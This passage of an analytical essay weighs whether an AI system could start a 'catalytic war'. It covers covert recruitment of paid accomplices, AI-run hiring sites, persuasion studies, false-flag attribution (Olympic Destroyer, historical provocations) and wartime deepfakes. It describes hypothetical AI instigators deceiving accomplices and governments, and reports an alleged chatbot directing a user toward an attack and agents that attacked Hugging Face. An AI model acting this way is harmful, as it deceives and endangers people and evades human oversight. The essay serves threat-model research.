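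The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, counts such cases with the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 people who took part. About 95% of these people had no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Eleven were under 18, and 44 had a criminal record. Money was the most important motive, and only 26 people, or 15%, clearly supported the Kremlin. All but one of those 26 knew they were acting for Russian intelligence, and most still accepted payment. Euractiv's *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) also identifies money as the main motive.

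ICCT describes no clear case of coercion, though people who acted under threat may have reason to keep quiet about it. It also doesn't count how many of the 172 people were wrong about who they were working for. It says only that the youngest often didn't know who the real client was, and that handlers misled some far-right extremists about the purpose of an attack.

A few incidents were more provocation than sabotage. In September 2025, Serbian police arrested 11 people whom investigators connected to green paint on Jewish sites in Paris and severed pigs' heads outside mosques in and around the city. French authorities blame Russia. This resembles the hypothesis on a small scale, since a concealed party used strangers to inflame a quarrel between other people, but the quarrel was between communities inside one country. The group was also reportedly trained in person by a twelfth Serbian,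 who is still at large. An AI system would need another accomplice to provide that training.

ICCT gives no totals for arrests or convictions, so these figures cannot show how often the police catch such people. The recent cases it highlights include the 11 arrests in Serbia, five in Poland and four in France. The three men who blew up a railway line in eastern Poland in November 2025 went straight back to Belarus.

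It is just as hard to say how often investigators identify the sponsor. ICCT includes an incident only once there is evidence against Russia, so every case on its list has a sponsor. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, while ICCT attributes 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. Many of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, and some may not have been sabotage. But ICCT says the authorities rarely identify the perpetrators, which makes it difficult to find out who paid them.

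Identification is also often slow. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its latest update, 29 happened before the summer of 2025, including 20 in 2024. Many such cases become public only when an investigation ends.

Courts have sometimes established what a minor participant's work was for. In August 2026 a German court convicted a Ukrainian man over a plot to send parcel bombs (Euronews, *Ukrainian national convicted by German court over links to Russian sabotage plot*, 2026). The court found that the Russian organisers had meant the shipments to reveal opportunities for later sabotage (The Jerusalem Post, *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot*). According to a Russian-language report by Radio Svoboda, the man received one year and three months in prison, and intelligence services think he may actually be Russian.

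Low-paid recruits also fail often. Polish authorities have stopped many arson attempts before anyone lit a fire, according to *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from the London defence institute RUSI. Newswav's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits* reports that Poland's internal security service now sees Russia turning from one-time recruits to professional networks with ties to organised crime. The amateurs may not have been good enough. If so, an AI instigator would face the same problem, and professional criminals would probably ask more questions about a client they had never met.

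The European cases are good evidence that some people will commit serious crimes for an employer they cannot identify, but weaker evidence that an AI system could find such people. Russia could recruit through intelligence officers, prison contacts and friends of friends, and many of its recruits came through somebody they already knew.

### AI systems that hire people

In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, by the company's own count. The commentary's author joined mostly out of curiosity, so the number of people looking for work is probably smaller. No legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so it is unclear who the employer is when something goes wrong.

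*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February, soon after the launch. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had come through channels meant for software. This does not prove that an AI system acted alone, because a person can use the same channels or supervise an agent that does. The count could also be too low, because an agent can operate the ordinary website through a browser. One $90 task, for the design of a robot shell, included the explanation "I need a body" and received 31 applications.

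Workers could not reliably find out who was hiring them. The site labelled the poster as human for 300 of the 303 tasks, including every task that had arrived through a software channel. The tasks still drew 50,953 applications, and the median payment was $25.

Mehta and Deshkumar judged dozens of the tasks to be abusive and sorted them into six classes, which included account fraud and impersonation but not violence. They saw only public listings, not private messages, and only from the site's first weeks, when much of the activity came from early enthusiasts.

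Little of the advertised work seems to have happened. Of the 37 tasks marked as complete, 35 had no record of a worker filling the job. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. In *Boss Moves*, Wilkins says an AI bot pestered the reporter, first on the site and then at a work email address, and concludes that AI agents are bad at managing people. The company gives a more favourable account on the website of its investor Y Combinator, where it describes collecting data for robotics firms and helping to run an AI-managed laundromat. It also says these projects are teaching it how agents recover from operational failures, so failures evidently still occur.

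AI systems have hired people for small lawful jobs, and quite possibly for some fraudulent ones. To hire people for more serious jobs, an agent would need money. ICCT reports that most saboteurs who travelled abroad for an attack received only a few hundred euros. An AI agent with a steady income could afford that, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 could not raise enough money to buy a phone number.

### An alleged mission near Miami airport

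The closest known case to an AI system directing someone towards violence involved no payment. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that Joel Gavalas brought against Google in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan. The lawsuit alleges that Gemini, in the persona of an "AI wife", sent Jonathan to cause a "catastrophic accident" near a city's main airport and to leave no witnesses or records. He did not carry out an attack. According to the lawsuit, the episode was part of an escalating series of delusions, and he later killed himself.

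These are a grieving family's allegations, and no court had ruled on them when O'Brien wrote. If they are accurate, a chatbot can draw a vulnerable person into planning serious violence without help from another person. They would not show that Gemini had a goal of its own that an attack would serve, because chatbots tend to build on what users tell them, and a story developed that way could lead to the same instructions. A deluded accomplice would also be a poor choice for a plot that depended on timing and secrecy.

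No case described here establishes that an AI system recruited people for violence on its own initiative. The recruiters in the European attacks were working for a state, as far as investigators have determined, and the tasks on RentAHuman were not violent.

### Persuasion and refusal

Several recent experiments have measured how well AI systems persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four of them, with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it in writing for about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

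The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best of them could win £1,000. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Debaters who received extra coaching were still less persuasive than the AI systems, except when the researchers made the AI systems write as briefly and slowly as a person.

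The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among people who answered again after a median of ten months, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on a new donation. A plot lasting several weeks would fall between the first measurements and these follow-ups. An AI system could also keep talking to its accomplices throughout the plot, which the experiments did not test.

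Persuading people to agree is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to talk with an AI system about one of eight real petitions or, in the control group, a neutral subject. The conversations lasted about seven minutes, and those about a petition raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI system that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If that holds for more serious acts, an AI system would be more likely to get help from people who already have a grievance than from people it tries to convert.

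That is very uncertain, because neither study measured whether anyone would break the law, risk prison or hurt somebody. Signing a petition is legal and takes a minute, and the participants in both studies were strangers whom the researchers had paid to have the conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that AI's advantage may not hold over persuaders whom people already know and trust, and many of Russia's recruits dealt with people they knew and trusted.

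*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on dishonest orders, from 13 experiments. In one, 597 people reported ten die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they made the reports themselves, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they could leave the reporting to a machine and set a dial between accuracy and profit. People seem to cheat more readily when they do not have to state explicitly what they are asking for.

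In that experiment people directed machines, which is the reverse of an AI instigator directing people. Later experiments in the series are more relevant because they also tested how people respond to someone else's dishonest instructions. Human participants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Most of the AI models complied far more often. But the instructions came from other people rather than an AI, and lying about a die roll for a few cents is far less serious than arson.

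A boss known to be an AI might have even less influence. *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions* reports four experiments in which 1,701 participants followed unethical instructions more often from a human supervisor than from an AI one. The experiments predate the current generation of AI systems. People's greater reluctance to obey an AI would also offer little protection against one that pretends to be human, as an AI planning a disguised attack presumably would.

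### Reach and exposure

A recruiter who can approach thousands of people at once needs only a few to agree, so a refusal rate that would ruin an army hardly matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that scams and influence campaigns used to be limited by a shortage of people to conduct the conversations, and that AI removes this limit. People with little rank or influence can also do serious harm. Richterova (2026), in *‘You Attacked the Home of a Very High-Ranking Individual in Britain’*, treats the fires at the home of Keir Starmer, the British prime minister at the time, as part of Russia's sabotage campaign.

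Everyone who refuses is a potential witness. Suppose a recruiter approaches 100 people and 99 refuse. If each of the 99 has a 1% chance of telling the police, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does. These figures are invented, and the police might not take a strange message seriously. Still, approaching more people makes it more likely both that someone will accept and that someone will report the offer.

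People who agree to help are a greater danger to the plot, because the police may catch them. This happened to agents in the Lavon affair, an Israeli bombing plot in Egypt in 1954. About 90% of the people in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person, so an arrest can often lead to a second suspect. An AI system's accomplices would also leave records of messages and payments, and Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegation involving machines may leave more evidence than delegation between people.

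Deceived accomplices can reveal less because they do not know who instigated the attack, and what they do reveal may be wrong. A man who believes he worked for Russia will tell the police so, and his confession would point investigators at the wrong government. Treating a suspect's belief about his employer as proof would be a mistake, particularly in a country that already expects Russian sabotage. The payments and the accounts that sent the messages are better evidence, although tracing them takes time.

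An arrest can stop the plot if it comes before the attack, but a later one helps only if investigators learn enough before leaders retaliate. In the European cases, learning enough has often taken months. Human accomplices would therefore be a serious weakness in a long or complicated plan, but less of one in a single crude attack during a crisis. A few of the people Russia hired have already shown they would carry out such an attack without knowing who wanted it.

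## Whether the disguise would hold

Accomplices who don't know who they worked for cannot reveal it, but investigators have other ways of finding out. Investigators may not need to identify the instigator, C, because the plot fails if they cast enough doubt on B's guilt before A's leaders commit to retaliation.

### How investigators find out who was responsible

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe three levels of work after an attack on a computer network. Technical analysts establish how the intruders got in and what their software did. Other analysts add political context and secret intelligence, and develop competing explanations. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. The conclusions usually become less certain at each level, because a computer's records may show exactly how an intrusion worked without showing who wanted it.

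According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, investigators trace a cyberattack by combining technical evidence, including the attackers' methods, malicious software and servers, with analysis of who had a reason to attack. None of this is conclusive by itself. Cisco Talos' *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* notes that two unconnected groups can use code from the same source, and that a group may copy features of another's code to mislead analysts.

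The best attributions also use evidence from beyond the attacked computers. In 1998 American officials discovered that foreign spies had broken into the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Investigators began with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications and reports from human sources. They also studied old overhead images of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, this wider intelligence allowed investigators to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

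Intelligence of this kind is probably C's biggest problem. C may control what it leaves at the scene of an attack, but it usually cannot see what A has collected elsewhere. If A has been intercepting the calls of B's officials, it may hear them asking one another who did it. To prevent that, C would need something like the abilities of U3, which monitors both sides' intelligence services in Clymer's story. But if A hears nothing incriminating, it still can't be sure that B is innocent, because B's officials may have been careful.

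Physical attacks often provide other clues, such as uniforms, markings on weapons and a location that can narrow the list of suspects. Syria could have recognised Israeli F-15s from their type and flight path without identifying the pilots. Hired civilians provide fewer such clues, so investigators depend more on arrests, payments and evidence from the scene. Rid and Buchanan also name two attacks whose perpetrators were still in dispute when governments had to make major decisions: the use of chemical weapons in Ghouta, Syria, in 2013 and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014.

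*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper by Los Alamos researchers, says existing technical methods are good enough that a nuclear attacker could not expect to escape blame. Satellites detect a missile launch and show where it took place. A smuggled bomb has no launch to detect, so investigators would have to rely on nuclear forensics, the analysis of radioactive material for signs of its origin. But identifying the country that produced the material would not show who used it. That country's government might have ordered the attack, or someone might have stolen the material from its stores, and the attacked country would need other intelligence to tell which.

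Ideally, officials then state how sure they are. In 2020, the British government said it had "high confidence" that a Russian unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible for a series of cyberattacks. The percentage is the estimated likelihood that the conclusion is true, while the level of confidence describes the quality of the evidence behind it. But Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that governments mentioned technical evidence only occasionally and levels of confidence in only a few cases. Publishing more could expose their sources. A might therefore have excellent evidence that B is innocent and still be unable to show it to its own angry public.

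### How much time there is

Rid and Buchanan warn that the less time investigators have, the worse their attribution will be, and that in serious cases political events may move faster than the investigation. How long leaders can wait depends on the attack. When a warning system reports incoming missiles, they have minutes. After a bombing or a cyberattack they can take as long as they like, although the public may demand a quick response. India launched missile strikes on Pakistan on 7 May 2025, 15 days after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Those 15 days are a useful indication of how long investigators might have between a massacre and a military response when nuclear-armed neighbours already distrust each other.

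### The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics

The best-documented disguise in a cyberattack involved Olympic Destroyer, malicious software that struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), it temporarily paralysed computer systems ahead of the opening ceremony and shut down display monitors. It was built to wipe data and could have done more damage if administrators had not isolated it and replaced the affected machines.

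The false signs implicated several countries. Within days, research teams around the world had found features they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The most convincing sign was a digital fingerprint in the software. SecurityWeek reports that it perfectly matched known programs from Lazarus, a North Korean group, and nothing else in Kaspersky's database. North Korea was a believable culprit because it and the United States had spent much of the previous year threatening each other.

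On 14 February, five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) found no conclusive evidence of who was responsible, and suggested that the strange mixture of code might be a deliberate attempt to confuse investigators. Kaspersky then found inconsistencies while investigating on site at a South Korean target. On 9 March, four weeks after the attack, it published evidence that someone had planted the North Korean fingerprint.

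Governments took much longer to name the real attacker in public. On 19 October 2020, 32 months after the attack, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) attributed the attack to Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which it said had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The United States announced charges against six of the unit's officers the same day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) accuses two of them of developing parts of the software, and says the operation followed a ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag. It credits help from the authorities of South Korea, New Zealand and other countries, British intelligence, and companies including Google and Cisco. No court has tried the men, so the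 charges remain unproven.

A government may know who carried out an attack long before it is willing to say so, so the 32 months don't measure how long intelligence agencies were in doubt. The four weeks that Kaspersky needed are more relevant to catalytic war, because clearing North Korea would have removed the reason to retaliate against it even if nobody had yet identified Russia.

A short calculation shows why a perfect match was weaker evidence than it looked. Suppose that investigators begin by thinking that North Korea is as likely as not to be responsible, and that its software always carries the fingerprint. Let *f* be the chance that an attack by somebody else would carry the fingerprint too. After finding it, they should put the probability that North Korea is guilty at

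1 / (1 + *f*).

If the fingerprint could appear elsewhere only by a coincidence of one in 1,000, the probability is 99.9%. If there is also a 20% chance that another attacker would have planted it, the probability falls to about 83%. To be 95% sure, investigators would need *f* to be no more than about 5%. A second, independent piece of evidence could lower *f* enough. If an impostor had only a one in ten chance of producing that as well, *f* would fall to 2% and the probability would rise to 98%. These figures are invented, but they show why investigators value evidence from a source the attacker could not have reached.

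The case is moderately encouraging, because private researchers without a government's secret sources exposed an experienced intelligence service's disguise within a month. But nobody was about to go to war over the opening ceremony, so the researchers could take their time. A deadly attack would attract far more investigators and also far more pressure for an early answer. The record of disguised attacks is biased too, because it leaves out any that nobody has seen through.

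### Fakes in the wars of 2025 and 2026

Synthetic media have had their largest tests in recent wars, starting with the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, collected 1,200 posts about it from several social media platforms. Most of the deception was crude. The most common method on both sides was to present old or unrelated footage as new, and clips from video games also drew millions of views. The Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM (2025) found a similar pattern. Of the 101 fact-checks it published that month, 69 were about the conflict. About 64% of the total dealt with old or unrelated material, while only 13 fact-checks dealt with AI.

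Some of the AI fakes nevertheless reached large audiences. A fake image of a Pakistani cricket stadium in ruins after an Indian strike got 9.6 million views from a single post on X. A journalist and an Indian news channel shared a fabricated video of a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two fighter jets. RNZ (2025) describes a deepfake that reached debates on mainstream news programmes before anyone debunked it.

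Corrections were slow and patchy. In the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025), an Indian fact-checker said a month's worth of misinformation had arrived within a few hours. Of the 437 posts on X that Khan and colleagues examined, only 73 (17%) carried a Community Note, a correction written by other users. The stadium image still had none when they published. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) also found that the platform had not moderated some false claims with millions of views.

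Around midnight on 12 May, several influential Indian accounts posted nearly identical false claims that leaking radiation had caused a medical emergency in Pakistan. They used hospital photographs from the COVID-19 pandemic, and one account added a forged government letter. The claims raised a serious fear for nuclear-armed states at a dangerous moment, just after the fighting, but Pakistan's government could easily find out whether its own facilities were leaking.

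Khan and colleagues believe that online falsehoods contributed to escalation. Digital Rights Foundation's *Disinformation, Platform Power and the India-Pakistan Crisis of 2025* (2026) also warns that AI can destabilise fragile situations by spreading false narratives and inciting violence. Their concern about public anger is reasonable, but Khan and colleagues do not identify a military decision that depended on a fake. India's first strikes followed a real massacre and came before most of the false battlefield footage. An Indian minister did share a false report of an Indian naval attack on Karachi, illustrated with a picture of a 2023 exercise, but this was a convenient falsehood about his own side's success. An instigator would need a senior politician like him to believe that the enemy had attacked and to order a response.

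AI seems to have produced a larger share of the false material in the war between Israel and Iran the following month. The Jerusalem Post describes an Israeli Internet Association study of 592 fact-checks from 23 countries, in which about a fifth of the false content was AI-generated and more than 70% was real footage taken out of context. An Iranian newspaper's official account posted an AI-generated video of Tel Aviv in ruins, and the video stayed online after fact-checkers exposed it, according to EDMO's *The First AI War*.

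AI fakes had become much more common by the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* (2026) counted more than 5,000 Community Notes that mentioned AI-generated content in the first weeks of the war. Their share of all notes had risen from 1.5% around the 2024 American election to 7% or 8%. These figures reflect suspicion as much as fakery, since a note may wrongly call a real image artificial.

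Governments were among those spreading the fakes. The Journal's *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026) describes an AI-generated video of a burning tower in Bahrain, shared by accounts associated with Iran's government. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that Iran's embassy in Austria published an AI-generated picture of a child's bloodstained schoolbag, which journalists detected with a Google tool.

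Journalists exposed many fakes within days. Atkinson (2026) was already refuting a second wave on 6 March in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*. Leaders could sometimes refute fakes themselves. When a claim spread that an American ship was burning, President Trump replied that it had not even been shot at (Euronews, 2026). A navy knows whether its own ship is on fire, so a fake of this kind is unlikely to deceive that country's government.

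None of these investigations found a government that took military action because of synthetic media. That is reassuring but far from conclusive, because they counted posts and corrections and had no access to what leaders saw or believed. The fakes they studied were also mostly propaganda by the warring sides and their supporters, whereas an instigator might show a single forgery to a few officials, and no public fact-checker would see it.

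Grok, the chatbot built into X, also made the opposite mistake of rejecting genuine evidence. After strikes on a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 168 people, it misidentified a real photograph of the destruction for hours as an old one from Afghanistan. It also labeled videos of Israel's prime minister as deepfakes. In a catalytic crisis, errors like these could discredit the evidence that would clear B.

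Minab also shows that establishing who carried out an attack is much harder than establishing that it happened. Journalists located the school using satellite images and witnesses' videos. But five days into the war, nobody had claimed responsibility, and the EBU still described the origin of the strikes as unknown.

### Whether AI helps attackers or investigators more

The Los Alamos researchers fear that AI could make it impossible to attribute attacks with confidence. They suggest it might lead to weapons that are very hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and biological weapons whose effects appear only after a long delay. It might also produce so much disinformation that nobody can tell who was responsible. An American counter-intelligence official told Defense One that AI had "made deception scalable" and that every source of information would become increasingly suspect.

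Fake reports can delay an investigation by their number, even if most are poor. Suppose a team can check 50 reports a day and normally receives 40. If AI raises the number received to 200, the backlog grows by 150 reports a day, and the report that would have cleared B, the country wrongly blamed, may be among those still unchecked.

Investigators have AI as well. Admiral Bradley said it has made intelligence analysis much faster, and cited the April 2026 rescue of an F-15 pilot shot down behind enemy lines. An intelligence official described systems that combine dozens or even thousands of data sources and update every 15 minutes. That speed could help analysts check a suspicious video against satellite images, or a claimed troop movement against radio traffic.

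Rid and Buchanan argued in 2014 that attribution favours the defender in one respect, because a single mistake by an intruder is enough to give investigators a lead. Software that can read every record of an intrusion should find more of these mistakes. A very careful AI attacker might make fewer, but OpenAI's agents were not careful in 2026 and left behind a message board and thousands of pages of written reasoning.

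AI probably helps most at the technical level, where there is a lot of data and the questions are precise. It cannot give A an informant in B's government, and it has less evidence to analyze on why somebody ordered an attack. Its analysis can also be wrong, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed.

Faster attribution makes war less likely only if decisions to retaliate do not speed up just as much. Kaspersky took 28 days to expose the false fingerprint, and India took 15 days to strike after Pahalgam. If AI cut the investigation to ten days and the response still took 15, investigators would finish in time. If AI also cut the response to five days, they would again be too late.

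AI will probably make it harder to deceive a well-equipped intelligence service for months, but easier to confuse it for the first few days. Identifying the culprits later would help bring them to justice, but it would do less to prevent a catalytic war, in which the first days matter most. Rid and Buchanan think only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with great certainty, and some nuclear-armed states have much better intelligence than others. A disguise that fails to fool the United States might still fool a country that has fewer satellites and a hostile neighbour minutes away by missile.

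### When the attacker is an AI system with no known controller

Finding the real attacker may still leave open the most important question, whether a state was behind the attack. Police caught Gavrilo Princip at the scene when he assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. Austria-Hungary's main concern was whether he was acting for the Serbian state, and it declared war on Serbia a month later.

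An AI agent would make this problem worse. If A's investigators correctly traced an attack to an agent and identified the AI model it runs on, they would know who built the model but not who was using it, particularly if the developer had published it for anyone to download. Their usual next step would be to look for a person. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike linked a hacker's online name to a man in China, then used the man's photographs to link him to a military headquarters in Shanghai. If the agent is self-sustaining, there may be no such person to find. To the investigators, this would look the same as a case in which B's intelligence service had hidden its officers well.

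Investigators may fill gaps in the evidence with what they already believe. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who trace a cyberattack to a few local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders. Panda's argument that a frightened government would take C for B's weapon relies on the same tendency.

If an agent runs on its developer's computers, the developer's records can establish whether it carried out an attack. OpenAI used its models' transcripts to establish that they had attacked Hugging Face. But the delays in the Hugging Face and Australian cases suggest that the answer might come too late. An agent running a published model on rented machines might leave no such records with any developer.

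B could support its denial by helping A find and shut down the agent's servers, although A might suspect B of giving up a tool it no longer needed. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, a simulated crisis, faced this kind of uncertainty.

The Los Alamos researchers add that threats of retaliation might have no effect on an AI system outside human control. That would give A's leaders an incentive to conclude that B controls the agent, because they could then use their existing military plans. If they conclude that it acted alone, they have nobody to punish and no obvious way to deter the next attack.

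## Whether leaders would go to war over it

Leaders who blame the wrong country for an attack still have to decide to go to war with that country. Staged attacks have preceded several wars, but in the best-known cases, members of the government or army that wanted the war arranged them.

### Staged attacks from inside the state

On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Polish insurgents seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, broadcast a short message in Polish and left behind the body of a man they had arrested the day before. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. The staged attack had no effect on the decision to invade. Hitler had first set the invasion for 26 August, and on 22 August he had told his generals that he would supply a propaganda reason for the war and that its credibility did not matter.

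The Soviet Union did much the same to Finland that November. It announced that Finnish guns had shelled the border village of Mainila and killed four Soviet soldiers, an incident that most historians believe the Soviets staged. Finland answered that it had no guns within range and proposed a joint investigation. The Soviets refused and invaded four days after the alleged shelling. In a catalytic crisis, B's best response would probably be to propose a joint investigation, as Finland did. Unlike a government that staged the attack itself, one that has honestly blamed the wrong country has good reason to accept.

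Mukden is a closer parallel, because the Japanese cabinet did not want the war that followed. On 18 September 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, Japan's garrison in Manchuria, set off a small explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden and blamed Chinese soldiers. The damage was so slight that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. The army attacked the local Chinese garrison that night and occupied nearly all of Manchuria within five months, while ministers in Tokyo tried and failed to limit the fighting. A League of Nations inquiry concluded in 1932 that the army had not acted in legitimate self-defence, but by then Japan had set up a puppet state in Manchuria.

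The Kwantung Army's officers did not have to persuade their government, because they commanded the troops who did the fighting. An outsider has no troops. It could send false orders, as U3 does in Clymer's story, but soldiers would presumably stop once they discovered the orders were false, whereas the Kwantung officers kept going because they wanted Manchuria.

### Provocation by a third party

In 1954 Israel tried to interfere in relations between Britain and Egypt, in a plot later known as the Lavon affair. Britain was about to withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal zone, and Israeli military intelligence wanted them to stay as a restraint on Egypt. It had a small group of Egyptian Jews plant firebombs at targets that included American libraries in Cairo and Alexandria, so that Britain would blame Egyptian radicals and decide the country was too unstable to leave. That July a bomb went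 off early in one man's pocket, and the police soon caught most of the group. Britain signed the withdrawal agreement in October. Egypt hanged two members of the group, and Israel's defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, resigned amid an argument over who had given the order.

Israel wanted only to delay Britain's departure, which is much less than starting a war. Even without the accident, the plot would probably have failed, because Britain had strong reasons to leave, including the cost of its bases, and a few fires did not change them.

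The Six-Day War of 1967 may be the nearest thing to a successful provocation. In May the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. The report was false, and Egypt's chief of staff found no sign of the troops when he went to Syria to check. President Nasser moved his army into Sinai anyway and then closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel attacked on 5 June. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet officials knew the report was false and what they hoped to achieve. Nasser went ahead after his own general had found nothing, so he seems to have treated the report more as an opportunity to act than as a reason to.

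An unexplained event can also push a country towards war without any plot. Pischedda and Cheon, in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, give the example of the USS Maine, an American warship that exploded and sank in Cuba in 1898. "Remember the Maine" became a rallying cry for war against Spain, although it was unclear whether Spain was responsible. Many Americans already wanted Spain out of Cuba, so they took the explosion as confirmation of their case.

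There is no clear example of a hidden third party starting a war between two governments that both wanted to avoid one. Historians could have missed some cases, because a war started by a perfectly hidden plot would look like an ordinary war. But wars between states are rare and historians have studied most of them closely, so there are unlikely to be many undiscovered plots. Catalytic war is therefore either very hard to start or something few people have seriously tried. An AI instigator might try more often than governments have, but it would face the same difficulty.

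### Attacks by militants on India

The crises between India and Pakistan are the best evidence of how nuclear-armed rivals respond when a non-state group attacks one of them. In each crisis, India held Pakistan responsible for militants who operated from Pakistani territory.

On 13 December 2001, five gunmen attacked India's parliament and killed nine people. India blamed two Pakistan-based groups, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and the two countries sent close to a million soldiers to the border. The following May, gunmen killed more than 30 people at an army camp in Jammu, many of them soldiers' wives and children. American and British envoys pressed both governments to hold back, and Pakistan's president promised to stop militants from crossing into Indian-administered Kashmir. The armies went home late in 2002 without a war. India's main attack forces had taken about three weeks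 to reach the border after the parliament attack, which gave diplomats time.

In November 2008, ten Lashkar-e-Taiba gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai. India had unusually good evidence, including a captured gunman and recordings of the attackers' phone calls to handlers in Pakistan, but it did not strike Pakistan.

A hoax call made during the Mumbai attack resembled a third party's plot to start a war between nuclear powers more closely than any of the AI-generated fakes of recent years. The caller pretended to be India's foreign minister and threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The US secretary of state contacted the real minister, who denied making the call. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison.

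One man had reached a head of state by telephone and set off military movements that a nervous Indian government could have mistaken for preparations to attack. The deception worked because it came during a real crisis, when such a threat was believable. It went no further because a third country could call both sides.

By 2025 India had become more willing to use force. In 2016 it sent soldiers across the line that divides Kashmir, and in 2019 it sent aircraft to bomb a target inside Pakistan, each time within two weeks of a militant attack on its forces. After the massacre at Pahalgam in 2025, it struck nine sites. India and Pakistan then fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones, hitting each other's air bases, before agreeing to a ceasefire.

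India held back in 2008 with a living gunman in custody, but struck in 2025 while the Pahalgam gunmen were still at large and it had published much less evidence. The strength of the evidence therefore does not explain the different responses. The main change was that the government had become more willing to use force and more confident that it could do so without starting a nuclear war. This makes the hypothesis more worrying, because a disguised attack that confirmed what Indian leaders already believed might not have to withstand a long investigation before India acted on it.

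However, none of these crises became a full-scale war, even in 2025. Both governments found ways to stop after real killings and air strikes. But five crises are too few to show that the next one would also stay limited. If each had a one in ten chance of becoming a full-scale war, there would still be a 59% chance that none of the five did.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested how American officials and analysts might respond to an attack by AI agents. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants included 17 current or former government officials, seven of whom had served at the most senior level. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. A co-author of the paper, Michael Vermeer, also worked on RAND's study of extinction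 risk.

The participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but cannot say who is responsible.

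In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories, and nobody controls them or knows their motives.

In every run, participants spent the first turn discussing who was most likely responsible, particularly whether China was involved. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would need to respond assertively and move quickly to prevent further Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI system had done it, they thought the United States and China would have to cooperate immediately to lock down computer networks and stop the AI from spreading.

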